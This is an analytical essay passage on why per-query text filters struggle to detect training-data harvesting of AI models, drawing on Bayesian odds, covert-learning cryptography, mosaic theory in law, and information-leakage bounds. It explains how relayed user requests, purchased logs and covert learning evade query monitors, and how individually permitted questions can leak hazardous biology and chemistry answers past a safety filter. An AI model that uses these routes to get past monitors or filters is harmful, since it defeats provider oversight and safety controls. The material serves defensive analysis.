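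Researchers have derived similar limits for other defenses. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. study systems that compare each query with earlier ones to catch people who probe a model for inputs that fool it. They prove upper bounds on detection rates and relate them to false positive rates. Their setting differs from harvesting, but there too a provider cannot choose the two rates independently.

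### What one flag is worth

The distance describes a filter's performance over all traffic. A provider that has to decide about one particular exchange needs to know how likely that exchange is to be harvested. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio, where the likelihood ratio is H(x) / L(x).

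The prior odds come from the base rate and reflect what the provider knew before reading the text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a harvester is to send that text than a legitimate user is. If the ratio is 1, reading the text leaves the odds unchanged. If it is 10, the odds become ten times higher, but prior odds of one to a thousand still rise to only one to a hundred.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 biology exchanges that its safety filters permit, and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, come from harvesters. A second filter, meant to spot harvesting, blocks 5 percent of the harvested exchanges and 4 percent of the rest. It stops 500 harvested exchanges, misses the other 9,500, and blocks 39,600 legitimate ones. Blocking the same total number of exchanges at random would have stopped about 401 harvested ones.

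Working in odds gives the same result more quickly. A base rate of 1 percent means prior odds of 1 to 99. A flag is 5/4, or 1.25, times as likely for a harvested exchange as for a legitimate one, so the posterior odds are 1.25 to 99, or about 1 to 79.

The table varies the base rate and keeps the filter the same. The last column gives the likelihood ratio a flag would need for a flagged exchange to be as likely to be harvested as not.

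| Base rate | Share of flagged exchanges that are harvested | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 999 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 99 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 9 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 1 |

A filter can be useful even when the distance between the two groups is small. If 1 percent of harvested exchanges contain a phrase that legitimate users never write, a filter for that phrase has a true positive rate of 1 percent and a false positive rate of 0. The gap is 1 percentage point, the same as for the filter that flagged 5 percent of harvested exchanges and 4 percent of legitimate ones, but everything this filter flags is harvested. A provider should run it, even though it would miss the other 99 percent of the harvest.

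The total variation distance limits how much of a harvest a text filter can catch at a given rate of false flags on legitimate exchanges, and the likelihood ratio determines how far to trust a particular flag. If harvesters behave as the premises describe, the distance is small and the ratio is close to 1 for most exchanges.

### When the harvested query is a real user's query

The harvesters discussed so far imitate legitimate users, and may do so imperfectly. But in some of the cases that Anthropic described in September, the harvested queries came from real users who did not know about the harvesting.

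Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, according to Anthropic. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, and Anthropic says it used them to train its models. One request came from an engineer who was building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company and believed Kimi was doing the work. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment.

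When a company forwards a request unchanged, the harvested text is exactly what the customer wrote. If the people whose requests Moonshot relayed had sent the same requests directly to Claude, with nobody saving the answers for training, every text would be equally common in both situations. H(x) would equal L(x) for all x, so the total variation distance is zero by construction and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A filter would therefore flag the same share of the direct requests as of the relayed ones.

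This comparison assumes that Kimi and Claude have the same customers, when in practice they differ. Kimi's customers may write in Chinese more often or ask about different software. A filter could use these differences to get a true positive rate above its false positive rate, but it would be detecting where a person comes from, and it would treat a legitimate Chinese-speaking customer in Singapore as a suspect. A relay may also add its own text to requests, which can reveal the relay. Anthropic says that Moonshot later tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning from the exchanges it had saved. Those requests were unusual, unlike the customers' questions.

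Other companies obtained real users' queries in different ways. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also relayed requests to Claude without telling its customers, choosing those who used its models through certain coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later sent them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to collect such conversations from developers, because most of the harvesting began just as the free trial was ending. The timing fits this explanation, but companies also offer free trials for ordinary commercial reasons.

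The transcripts that SenseTime bought came from users who reached Claude through intermediaries, such as third-party applications and routing services, which logged and sold the conversations. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own access service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges.

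Purchased logs are even harder to filter than relayed requests. When Claude answered, nobody may have decided to train on the answer. A filter acts within seconds, but the logs might be sold weeks later, between two companies that the provider has never dealt with. The person who asked also had a real need for the answer, so blocking the exchange would have denied it to them as well as to the harvester. In the formulas, each exchange is either legitimate or harvested, which is a simplification here because these exchanges are both.

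It is unclear how much of the harvesting takes this form. The 300,000 relayed requests amount to slightly more than 1 percent of Anthropic's September count for Moonshot, but Anthropic presents them as one instance, so the total could be higher. Anthropic gives no count for the transcripts that SenseTime bought. Whatever the counts, the argument holds for any company that forwards its own customers' questions.

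### What cryptographers have proved about hidden learning

Relayed requests defeat a filter that reads one exchange at a time. Hiding from an observer who records every query and every answer is harder. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, define this problem precisely and prove that someone can sometimes learn from a system without such an observer being able to tell what is going on.

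Their starting example is a biologist whose laboratory experiments are visible to everyone. She wants to find a model that predicts which molecules bind to a protein, but she does not want onlookers to discover the model or even which models she is considering. In the formal version, a learner queries an unknown function by choosing inputs and receiving outputs. An algorithm for covert learning has to satisfy two conditions. The first, completeness, requires that the learner very probably ends up with a model almost as accurate as the best one in the class she chose in advance. Privacy concerns the observer. It requires that some efficient program, which knows nothing of the learner's aims and has only random examples of the function, can produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows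 no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

Even with a covert learner's complete record, a provider's monitor can have a true positive rate only negligibly higher than its false positive rate on customers whose queries are random inputs. If it flagged covert learners noticeably more often than those customers, it would be an efficient test that separates the real records from the fake ones, and the privacy condition rules out any such test.

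In covert learning, the two sets of records may be far apart in total variation distance, but finding the difference would take more computation than any realistic monitor can perform. Relayed requests are different because the texts are identical, so no amount of computing power would help.

Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible in two main cases. In the first, the learner queries a noisy parity function, which takes a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, with an occasional wrong answer. In the second, the learner can query any function that turns such a string into a yes or a no, and it ends up with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. This tree is about as accurate as the best tree of moderate size, meaning a size that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

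Both results assume, without proof, that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. The problem is to find the secret positions of a parity function from random examples, some of which have wrong answers. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve it. The result on parity functions assumes this for a version with few wrong answers. The result on decision trees makes a stronger assumption, that even programs with much longer running times cannot solve the standard version.

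Altering the answers does not necessarily stop such a learner either. Canetti and Karchmer extend their results to an intermediary who can change the answers before they reach the learner. If she starts with some genuine random examples, she will either notice the tampering and stop or, with high probability, still learn a good model.

One result needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only functions that depend on a few of their input bits, and the learner must hold random examples that the observer has never seen. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) mentions another unconditional version, in which the learner can query several servers instead of one. For a learner with a single server, the paper says it is unclear whether the assumption could be dropped without greatly weakening the observer.

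Canetti and Karchmer apply their theory to model extraction, the copying of a model through its query interface. Many proposed defenses monitor a customer's queries and try to judge whether they come from honest use or copying. Canetti and Karchmer write that covert learning algorithms can get around such defenses, which "raises concerns about the efficacy of query monitor defenses." Their caution is warranted for language models, for several reasons.

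The theorems are about functions that take a string of bits and return a single bit, whereas a language model takes text and returns text. Applied to a single yes-or-no judgment by a language model, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, the theorem would guarantee only the best decision tree of moderate size for that judgment. That tree might be inaccurate, and even an accurate one would not be a student model that can write code or explain a disease.

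The theorems also assume that honest customers send random inputs, so a covert learner's queries, which look like random strings of bits, blend in with theirs. People who use Claude or GPT send sentences, and a message of random characters would stand out. Extending the result to these models would require a proof that a learner can disguise its queries as ordinary language and still learn from them, and Canetti and Karchmer do not claim this.

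Finally, harvesters of language models mostly don't need covert learning. Canetti and Karchmer note that the idea is meaningful only where learning from random examples is hard. For parity functions it is believed to be hard, so the learner needs specially chosen queries and a way to hide them. A student language model, by contrast, improves by training on ordinary exchanges, which is why transcripts of other people's conversations are worth buying. A harvester can therefore use questions that need no disguise. The case against text filters for language models depends on this practical fact about training, and cryptography does not directly support it.

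### Impossible in principle, or too weak to act on

The conclusion that the text carries "little or no evidence" combines two claims of different strength. "No evidence" means that no filter could do better than chance, however well built or trained. This is true of relayed requests and purchased logs, because the harvested text and the legitimate text are the same. To detect harvesting in these cases, a provider needs information from outside the text, such as the fact that a request came through a fraudulent account.

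The amount of evidence in a single exchange can vary. A harvester who relies on one template leaves more evidence than one who copies real questions, and a more capable classifier may find differences that the current one misses. If a provider applies the filter only to accounts it already suspects, and half of their exchanges are harvested, more than half of the flags will be correct even with the weak filter in the example. But most of that accuracy comes from whatever made the accounts suspicious.

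Whether weak evidence is enough depends on how the provider will use it. Let C be the harm from blocking a legitimate exchange and G the benefit of blocking a harvested one. Blocking a flagged exchange is worthwhile only if the posterior odds that it was harvested are greater than C/G. At odds of 1 to 79, the benefit of stopping one harvested exchange would have to be more than 79 times the harm of turning away one legitimate user.

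Stopping a single harvesting exchange is probably not worth many mistaken refusals, because each exchange is only one training pair among a great many. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Anthropic, and a filter that caught 5 percent of them would have left about 2.85 million. A single answer about weapons could matter enormously, so a provider may reasonably accept many mistaken refusals to prevent it. A filter that blocks too much can therefore be defensible for blocking dangerous answers and still be a poor way to find harvesters.

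Anthropic's statement about biology shows how easily the two claims are confused. After describing several researchers whose work could lead to either medicines or weapons, Anthropic writes that reliably identifying a user's intent in such areas is not possible, and that a classifier therefore "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." Anthropic presents this as an impossibility but bases it on a handful of cases in which the classifier did not help. Those cases support the weaker claim that the text did not contain strong enough evidence to justify a block.

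Weak evidence can still justify a milder step than blocking. If a flag only leads the provider to check the account's records, a mistake does a legitimate user very little harm, so C is lower. A provider can also combine faint signals from many exchanges before it acts. Both steps require knowing which exchanges belong together, so neither is a judgment of one query's content alone.

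## The aggregation problem, where a collection is harmful and its items are not

A provider may identify a harvester by adding up faint signals from many exchanges, but it still has to judge what the harvested collection could be used for. The aggregation problem is that a collection can be harmful even when no single item in it is. Lawyers often call it the mosaic problem, because a single tile doesn't show the picture. Officials who guard government secrets, engineers who design databases and judges who review police surveillance all worked on it before language models existed.

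### Secrets made of harmless pieces

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency may withhold information that it has properly classified under an executive order, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. Usually the agency argues that the record itself contains a secret, but under the mosaic theory it can argue that a record that looks harmless would help an adversary who already holds other pieces of information.

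The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, endorsed this reasoning in Halperin v. CIA (1980), comparing a piece of intelligence information to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. According to a later opinion, available on FindLaw and Leagle, FBI director William Webster relied on the comparison in a 1982 article and described an FBI test called Operation Mosaic. Just Security reports that the government has invoked the theory more often since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

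David Pozen, then a Yale law student, discussed two of the cases in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. In North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft, the government wanted to close a class of deportation hearings to the press and public, arguing that details from the hearings could threaten national security when combined. The court agreed without looking at the hearings one by one. In Gerstein v. Department of Justice, a reporter asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI can use without immediately notifying the target. The government replied that adversaries could study the usage patterns and adjust. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release. Pozen confirmed that this was the only FOIA case until then in which a requester had beaten a mosaic claim.

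The current US rules for classifying documents apply the same idea. Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

Suppose a naval base posts three separate notices, about a party for a ship's families on April 30, a delivery of cold-weather clothing due the same day, and a canteen closing for all of May. Anyone who reads all three can guess that the ship will leave for northern waters around May 1. If the sailing date would qualify as a secret, officials may classify a file that combines the notices, even though each notice stays unclassified. They could not classify the file on that basis if one of the notices had announced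 the sailing.

The order also requires the official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and it bars classification when there is significant doubt about the need. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security cannot be classified. A collection must also reveal a new relationship, so it does not qualify just because it contains many similar facts.

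The order appears to be still in force. The Reporters Committee's guide described it as current in January 2025, and there is no sign of a replacement since. It applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it would rarely cover a private company's model answers. In practice, officials can restrict access to their own file but cannot stop a stranger from collecting the three notices. An AI provider is in much the same position, because the harvester assembles the collection somewhere else.

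### Databases that answer one question too many

In database engineering, the aggregation problem arises when a user may read any single record but should not be able to read many of them. For example, an intelligence agency can give a caller the one telephone extension they need, but its whole directory would show how large the agency is and how it divides its work.

Inference is the use of values a user is allowed to see to work out one they are not. Suppose a personnel database hides individual salaries but gives averages. A team of ten earns $60,000 on average, and after Ana joins, the average for eleven people is $61,000. Her salary is therefore 11 × 61,000 − 10 × 60,000 = $71,000. Each average is harmless on its own, and a rule that checks whether a reply contains somebody's salary would allow both.

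Privacy researchers had the same problem when they published data about people. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early efforts relied on removing names and other direct identifiers. Outsiders could still identify people whose remaining attributes formed a unique combination, especially with information from other sources. For example, a record with no name but a birth date, a postcode and an unusual job may match only one person.

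Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, replaced the question of whether a reply looks identifying with a limit on how much any one person's data can affect it. The system adds random noise to its replies. If D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, and M is the noisy procedure, then for every set S of possible replies

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

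A small ε means that the replies would have been almost as likely without that person's data. The limits add up, so k replies with a limit of ε each give a total of at most kε. An operator can therefore set a total in advance and stop answering when a user reaches it. This works only if the operator can count every reply and users don't pool the replies they receive.

Differential privacy would not solve training-data harvesting even if a provider could count perfectly. It hides individuals but leaves general patterns visible, because researchers want those patterns. A harvester also wants general patterns, such as how a good model sets out a proof or finds a fault in a program.

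### Three ways a collection can be harmful

Accumulation is harm that arises from many small amounts of the same thing. The police can watch a car pass on a public road without learning much about the driver. A record of its position over four weeks may show where the driver worships, which doctor they visit and where they spend the night. No single sighting is essential, and the police could lose a tenth of them and still learn much the same things. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law article on the mosaic theory, describes the theory as a claim that people can expect privacy in a certain amount of information without expecting it in the parts.

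In recombination, someone reassembles forbidden information from its pieces. For example, suppose a secret meeting could be in either the north building or the south building. One message reads "same building as last week", and another reads "last week we met in the north building". An outsider who sees only one of the messages has even odds of guessing the building, but seeing both reveals the location.

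Generalization causes harm when a model trained on permitted examples becomes able to do a forbidden task that none of them contains. A person can learn Spanish from ten thousand sentences about gardening and then write a threatening letter in it, even though no part of the threat was in the lessons. Anthropic's result on distilled models and dangerous capabilities is a comparable case.

A rule that judges each item separately and keeps no record divides all possible items into a permitted set P and a forbidden set. Someone who keeps asking can collect any part of P, so the rule prevents a collective harm only if everything in P, taken together, is harmless. This condition is hard to meet, though how hard depends on the kind of harm.

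| Kind of harm | What the collector needs | What a per-item rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Enough items of one kind, no matter which | Slow the collector down, or ban that kind of item for everybody |
| Recombination | Particular pieces that fit together | Prevent the harm if one piece is indispensable and the rule blocks it |
| Generalization | Examples that teach a skill the forbidden task also requires | Very little, short of banning the subjects that teach the skill |

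If a rule blocks a share p of the items at random, a collector who needs N of them has to request about N/(1 − p). Blocking 5 percent raises the number of requests by about 5 percent, and blocking 90 percent raises it tenfold. A tenfold increase might deter some collectors, but the rule would also block nine out of ten legitimate requests for the same kind of item.

A per-item rule works best against recombination. If nobody can build the whole without one recognizable piece, the provider can withhold that piece, which is roughly what filters against weapons information try to do. This fails when several common pieces can substitute for each other, or when many legitimate users also need the essential piece.

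A developer harvesting training data commercially wants a great many exchanges, few of them individually important, and hopes the student model will generalize beyond them.

### Claims that are hard to test

Pozen objects that the mosaic theory has no natural limit. Some information becomes more dangerous when combined with other information, but an agency could make that argument about almost anything. The requester cannot disprove it, because it refers to unknown adversaries who might use the information in unknown ways. Pozen therefore expected agencies to turn to the theory when they knew their other reasons for withholding information were weak.

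Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition who had studied government secrecy for 20 years, made a similar complaint to Defense Media Network. He thought the mosaic theory was so ambiguous that officials could use it to justify withholding material, and that more agencies were doing so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, says that overclassification persists, though it concerns classification in general more than mosaic claims.

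In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer considers it uncontroversial that harmless pieces of information can be harmful in combination, but he notes that people usually offer this fact as an argument. The possibility of a mosaic does not show that a particular record belongs to one. Pozen also accepts the fact. He points out that everyone combines pieces of information all the time, so every secrecy case is fundamentally a mosaic case, and he wants judges to examine mosaic claims as they would any other. He says courts should defer to the agencies' expertise without giving up their own review.

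Judges can do this, as Gerstein shows. The appeals court in Washington also reversed a judgment for the FBI in a suit over the bureau's own files on mosaic theory, because the FBI had not adequately explained how it handled the request (Justia, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, 2019). But these cases may be exceptions. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) found that courts upheld claims under the classified-information exemption despite substandard government submissions 76.2 percent of the time, and that the quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. That figure covers all such claims, not only those involving mosaics.

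Overreach is, if anything, a greater risk with model answers. A FOIA requester can ask a judge to review a refusal, but a biologist whose question a filter blocks can usually appeal only to the provider. Almost any answer about cells or proteins could be part of a harmful collection, so a provider that followed this reasoning consistently would refuse most biology questions.

The objection that nobody can test whether harmless items add up to a harmful collection is weaker for training data than for intelligence. An intelligence agency can't easily find out what a foreign service would deduce from a canteen notice, but a provider can train a model on a set of its own answers and measure what the model learns to do. This test covers only one collection and one student model, and the provider still doesn't know what other data a real harvester has. Even so, a provider that blocks harmless-looking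 answers because they might be harmful in combination could at least show that some collection of them is.

### How many items make a mosaic, and who counts them

In 2010, the appeals court in Washington brought the mosaic theory from national security cases into criminal procedure in United States v. Maynard. Police had tracked a car with a GPS device for 28 days. The court quoted a Supreme Court line that something trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to a person with a broad view, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* recounts. It held that the tracking as a whole was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable ones, although a single observation of the car on the road was not.

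Courts had traditionally examined each step of an investigation separately. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court judges the moving and the writing as two acts. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls this the sequential approach. It is structured much like a per-query content judgment, because each step passes or fails alone. When the Supreme Court reviewed Maynard as United States v. Jones in 2012, it decided the case on other grounds, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some version of the mosaic theory.

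Kerr, a law professor, argues that courts should reject the mosaic theory of Fourth Amendment searches. He does not dispute that scattered facts can add up to an intimate portrait, but he worries that judges would have to decide which facts count together and when the total becomes a search. He discusses many puzzles this would create for judges, most of which have a counterpart in training-data harvesting.

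| Kerr's question | Police surveillance | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much is enough? | Justice Samuel Alito thought 28 days was surely too long but did not say where the line was | Nobody has established how many exchanges give a student a dangerous skill |
| What is the unit? | A device records for one hour a day over 28 days, which could count as 28 days or 28 hours | One exchange can be a sentence or a long program |
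| Does a mosaic fade? | Police track a suspect for five days, then for three more a few years later | Saved answers last, though the model that wrote them goes out of date |
| Does collecting suffice? | The government gathers data but never analyzes it | A company saves answers but never trains on them |
| Whose items belong together? | Three suspects share three cars, each with its own tracker | One harvester uses thousands of accounts |

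The judges who favored the theory did not agree on a standard either. Alito asked whether an investigation went beyond what society expects of the police. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether the government could learn about someone's private life "more or less at will". In Maynard, Judge Douglas Ginsburg compared what the police had learned with what a stranger could have observed.

One reply is that the threshold is partly empirical. Bellovin (2014), in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, describes a paper in which two computer scientists, a law professor and a doctoral student used machine learning to study whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and at what point a mosaic forms. Kerr criticized the paper. Measurement can show how much a data set reveals, but someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

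*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) relays Kerr's observation that some lower courts accept the mosaic theory and others reject it, even after Carpenter v. United States, the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on phone location records.

Judge David Sentelle of the appeals court in Washington made a more basic objection, which Lawfare quotes: a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and the sum of any number of zeros is zero. This may be right about legal rights, but it is wrong about information, because the value of a set does not have to equal the sum of the values of its members. Each of the two messages about the secret meeting is useless to an outsider who has only that one, but together they settle the question.

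Kerr's problem of choosing a threshold is less serious for a provider than for a court. Kerr expected judges to need many years to work out the rules, and the technology to be obsolete by then. A provider can choose a rough limit today and change it next week. It also has milder options than a court, such as reviewing an account, so an arbitrary limit does less damage.

Counting is harder for a provider than it was for the police in Jones, who did the collecting themselves and knew whose car they were following. A provider first has to work out which of its accounts serve the same collector, and if the collector buys logs, there may be no such account.

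Kerr's own solution is to keep judging steps one at a time but to declare certain steps to be searches whenever they occur, as the Supreme Court did in Katz v. United States (1967). A provider could do the equivalent by blocking some kinds of answer no matter who asks. This is a sound policy for answers that are dangerous by themselves, but using it against harvesting would mean refusing ordinary answers about mathematics and code, the kind that most known campaigns collected.

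### From mosaics to language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They examine filters that use a text's meaning to decide whether it is permissible, usually with another language model as the judge, and argue that such filters have limits that a better judge can't remove.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, which language models routinely write. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide correctly for every program, from its description, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, such as being malware. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they note that detecting malicious programs is difficult in practice too. A filter can still be right about most programs that people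 request.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider a model that follows instructions perfectly and a recipient who can read a forbidden text in a disguised form. The filter cannot determine which disguises the recipient understands. If it had to forbid every text that might conceal forbidden content, it would have to forbid everything or nothing. They concede that existing models make mistakes and may not satisfy the assumption of perfect instruction-following. This result matters little for harvesting, because a harvester who wants ordinary answers has no reason to disguise them.

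Their third argument, about mosaics, bears on harvesting directly and does not depend on how the filter decides. Suppose a forbidden text w consists of permitted expressions e₁ to eₙ that fit together according to some structure S, so that

w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}).

A filter can check that each expression is in the permitted set. But if the expressions come from separate conversations, the filter has neither the other expressions nor S, so it cannot determine what they will form when combined. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose separate functions can each be ordinary code. They also note a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison a human through acts that each seem innocent to the robot performing them.

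A provider could in theory check the combinations as well. This might be feasible for a system that could give only a short list of fixed answers, but Glukhov and colleagues expect that in general there would be so many combinations that checking them would take an unreasonable amount of computation. A million permitted answers form about 500 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

They acknowledge that the argument has limits, because the person assembling the pieces has to know the structure and which pieces to request. A model that can write the letters of the alphabet has in a sense supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but anyone who could arrange them correctly would already know the text. The risk therefore depends on how much of the work remains after the pieces have arrived, which they say must be assessed case by case.

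A developer who trains a student model doesn't have to know the structure in advance, because training can pick up regularities across the examples, including ones the developer never noticed. The need to know the structure makes many mosaic attacks impractical for a person, but it may be weaker for a harvester, though only experiments can show how much weaker.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

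### Measuring what safe answers leak

A year later, in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues replaced the question of whether each answer is permissible with a measure of how much the answers help someone reach a forbidden conclusion. Consider a question whose correct answer the provider wants to keep from an adversary. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

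leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown relative to its starting value. The factor p₁ reduces the score when the adversary remains unsure. Without it, a rise from 10 to 90 percent would score the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, since both are ninefold. With p₁ included and logarithms to base 2, the first scores about 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03.

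Under this definition, an answer can leak information without containing anything forbidden, and leakage can also be measured for a collection of answers. In the example of the secret meeting, an outsider starts with a probability of 50 percent. After either message alone, the probability is still 50 percent, so the leakage is 0.5 · log(1) = 0. After both, it is 100 percent, so the leakage is 1 · log(2) = 1 bit.

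Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A weaker model gathered information from a stronger one protected by that filter, either by asking questions that were individually acceptable or through a standard attempt to trick the stronger model into answering directly. The acceptable questions leaked more information on average in all four comparisons, with a statistically significant difference in three, and the filter flagged them less often.

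The experiment used small open models from 2024 as the adversaries. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows a fact, which is far from being able to carry out dangerous work. The result supports the narrower point that evaluating one answer at a time can miss information that several answers provide together.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a limit on each answer would guarantee. Suppose a provider ensures that no single answer is expected to leak more than ε, and does so without looking at earlier exchanges, since the adversary can open a fresh conversation each time. They prove that the expected leakage over k answers satisfies

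total leakage ≤ k·ε + dependence term.

The dependence term measures how closely the answers are related, given the secret. If they are independent given the secret, the term is zero and the total leakage is at most k·ε, as in differential privacy. If they are related, the bound is weaker. In the meeting example, k·ε is zero because ε is zero, but the dependence term and the actual leakage are both 1 bit. A complete secret can therefore leak even when the limit per answer is zero.

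Even without dependence, the limit per answer has to shrink as the number of answers grows. To keep the total below 1 bit over 1,000 answers, a provider would have to hold each answer to 0.001 bits. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that achieves such a limit by returning the model's real answer only with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1),

where L is the largest expected leakage that any one question could produce. The rest of the time the user receives a safe reply, such as an empty one. If L were 0.5 bits, t would be 0.002, and users would receive one real answer in 500. The model's usefulness falls by the same factor for everybody whose question goes through the mechanism, with or without bad intentions.

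They also prove a more general trade-off for any mechanism that meets the limit. Users can still learn a lot if what they want to know has little connection with the forbidden answer, or if the replies steer an adversary toward harmless conclusions. When useful and forbidden knowledge largely overlap, as they do for many dual-use answers, a tight limit on the forbidden knowledge also tightly limits the useful knowledge.

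The allowance per answer is far smaller at the scale of a harvest. A total of 1 bit, spread evenly over the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted for Alibaba, would allow each answer less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. The formula gives only an upper bound, and the real leakage may be far lower, because most of those exchanges probably had nothing to do with any given secret and many would have repeated each other. A provider that knew which answers were related could safely allow more per answer, but a rule that judges one answer at a time lacks that information.

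The measure also requires someone to write down the forbidden question and its answer beforehand, and to make assumptions about what the adversary already believes. This suits recombination, where the pieces form a definite whole. With generalization, the harm is an ability that may not correspond to any question written down beforehand. A provider could discover it only by training a student model on the permitted answers and testing what it can do.

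## How harmless answers add up inside a trained model

Research teams have begun to run tests of this kind. Their results are easier to understand once you know how a student model can gain a skill from answers that contain no part of the forbidden task.

### Why a training set is not a jigsaw

Someone recombining answers needs particular pieces, and each piece appears in the finished result. When a developer trains a student model on saved answers, by contrast, the training algorithm adjusts one set of parameters until it fits all the answers reasonably well. The student then uses those parameters for every question it receives, including kinds of question that never came up in training.

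The smallest possible student model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that y = θ·x. Suppose a developer trains it on three examples, in which x is 1, 2 and 3 and y is 3.1, 5.9 and 9.0. The best-fitting θ is 2.99, so the student answers 29.9 for x = 10. A rule against answers about 10 would have allowed all three examples, since none of them mentions 10. Blocking any one example would have changed the student's answer only slightly, to between 29.8 and 30.1.

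In this example, the student's answer about x = 10 is wrong if the true relationship is a straight line only up to x = 5 and then bends. What a student learns tends to carry over better to nearby questions than to distant ones.

A language model has billions of parameters, but a similar calculation applies. Write s(θ) for the student's score on a forbidden task, and assume that it changes smoothly with the parameters. One small training step on N saved pairs changes the score by about

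change in s ≈ (η/N) · Σ gᵢ · ∇s,

where η is the size of the step, gᵢ is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the i-th answer more probable, and ∇s is the direction that raises the forbidden score fastest. The product gᵢ · ∇s is positive when the two directions partly agree. An answer therefore contributes to the forbidden task if learning to produce it changes the student in a way that also helps with that task. Whether the answer mentions the task does not enter the formula.

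Both directions depend on θ, so an answer's contribution depends on the student as well as on the text. An explanation that greatly improves one student may not improve another that already performs well on the subject. The provider has no access to the student and usually doesn't know which student the answer will reach.

Some facts can't be inferred from related examples. Nobody can work out a stranger's phone number from a thousand other phone numbers. If a forbidden task depends on an arbitrary fact like this, a filter can withhold that fact. Most demanding tasks need both such facts and general skill, and filters are much better at withholding the facts.

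### The contribution of a single answer

Suppose 10,000 permitted answers together raise a student model's score on a test of some forbidden task by 20 points out of 100, an average of 0.002 points per answer. Suppose also that a filter can measure each answer's contribution exactly and blocks any answer above a chosen threshold. If all the answers contribute equally, any threshold blocks either all of them or none. A threshold of 0.003 points lets them all through, and the student gains the full 20 points. A threshold of 0.001 blocks all 10,000, and it also blocks the same answers for everyone else who asks.

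Real answers differ in value, so a filter can remove the most valuable ones. If 100 of the 10,000 answers account for half the gain, each of those adds 0.1 points and each of the other 9,900 adds about 0.001. A threshold of 0.05 then removes the 100 answers and cuts the student's gain to 10 points. The remaining 10 points come from answers that are nearly all alike in value, so the filter can again only remove all of them or none.

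In practice, no provider could measure these contributions. On a test with 500 questions, one question is worth 0.2 points, a hundred times the average contribution of an answer. The score of a student that gets about half the questions right would also vary by about 2 points, through chance alone, between equally hard sets of 500 questions. The provider would have to remove about a thousand answers to change the score by that much.

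An answer's contribution also depends on what else the harvester has collected. If the first 1,000 answers add 10 points and the next 9,000 add another 10, each answer adds an average of about 0.01 points in the first group and 0.001 in the second. The harvester can train on the answers in any order, so the same text could belong to either group.

### Two students of one teacher

Permitted and forbidden work are especially similar in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026), a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defense might learn skills that also apply to attacks. OpenAI ran an internal study of how such capabilities pass from a teacher model to a student model.

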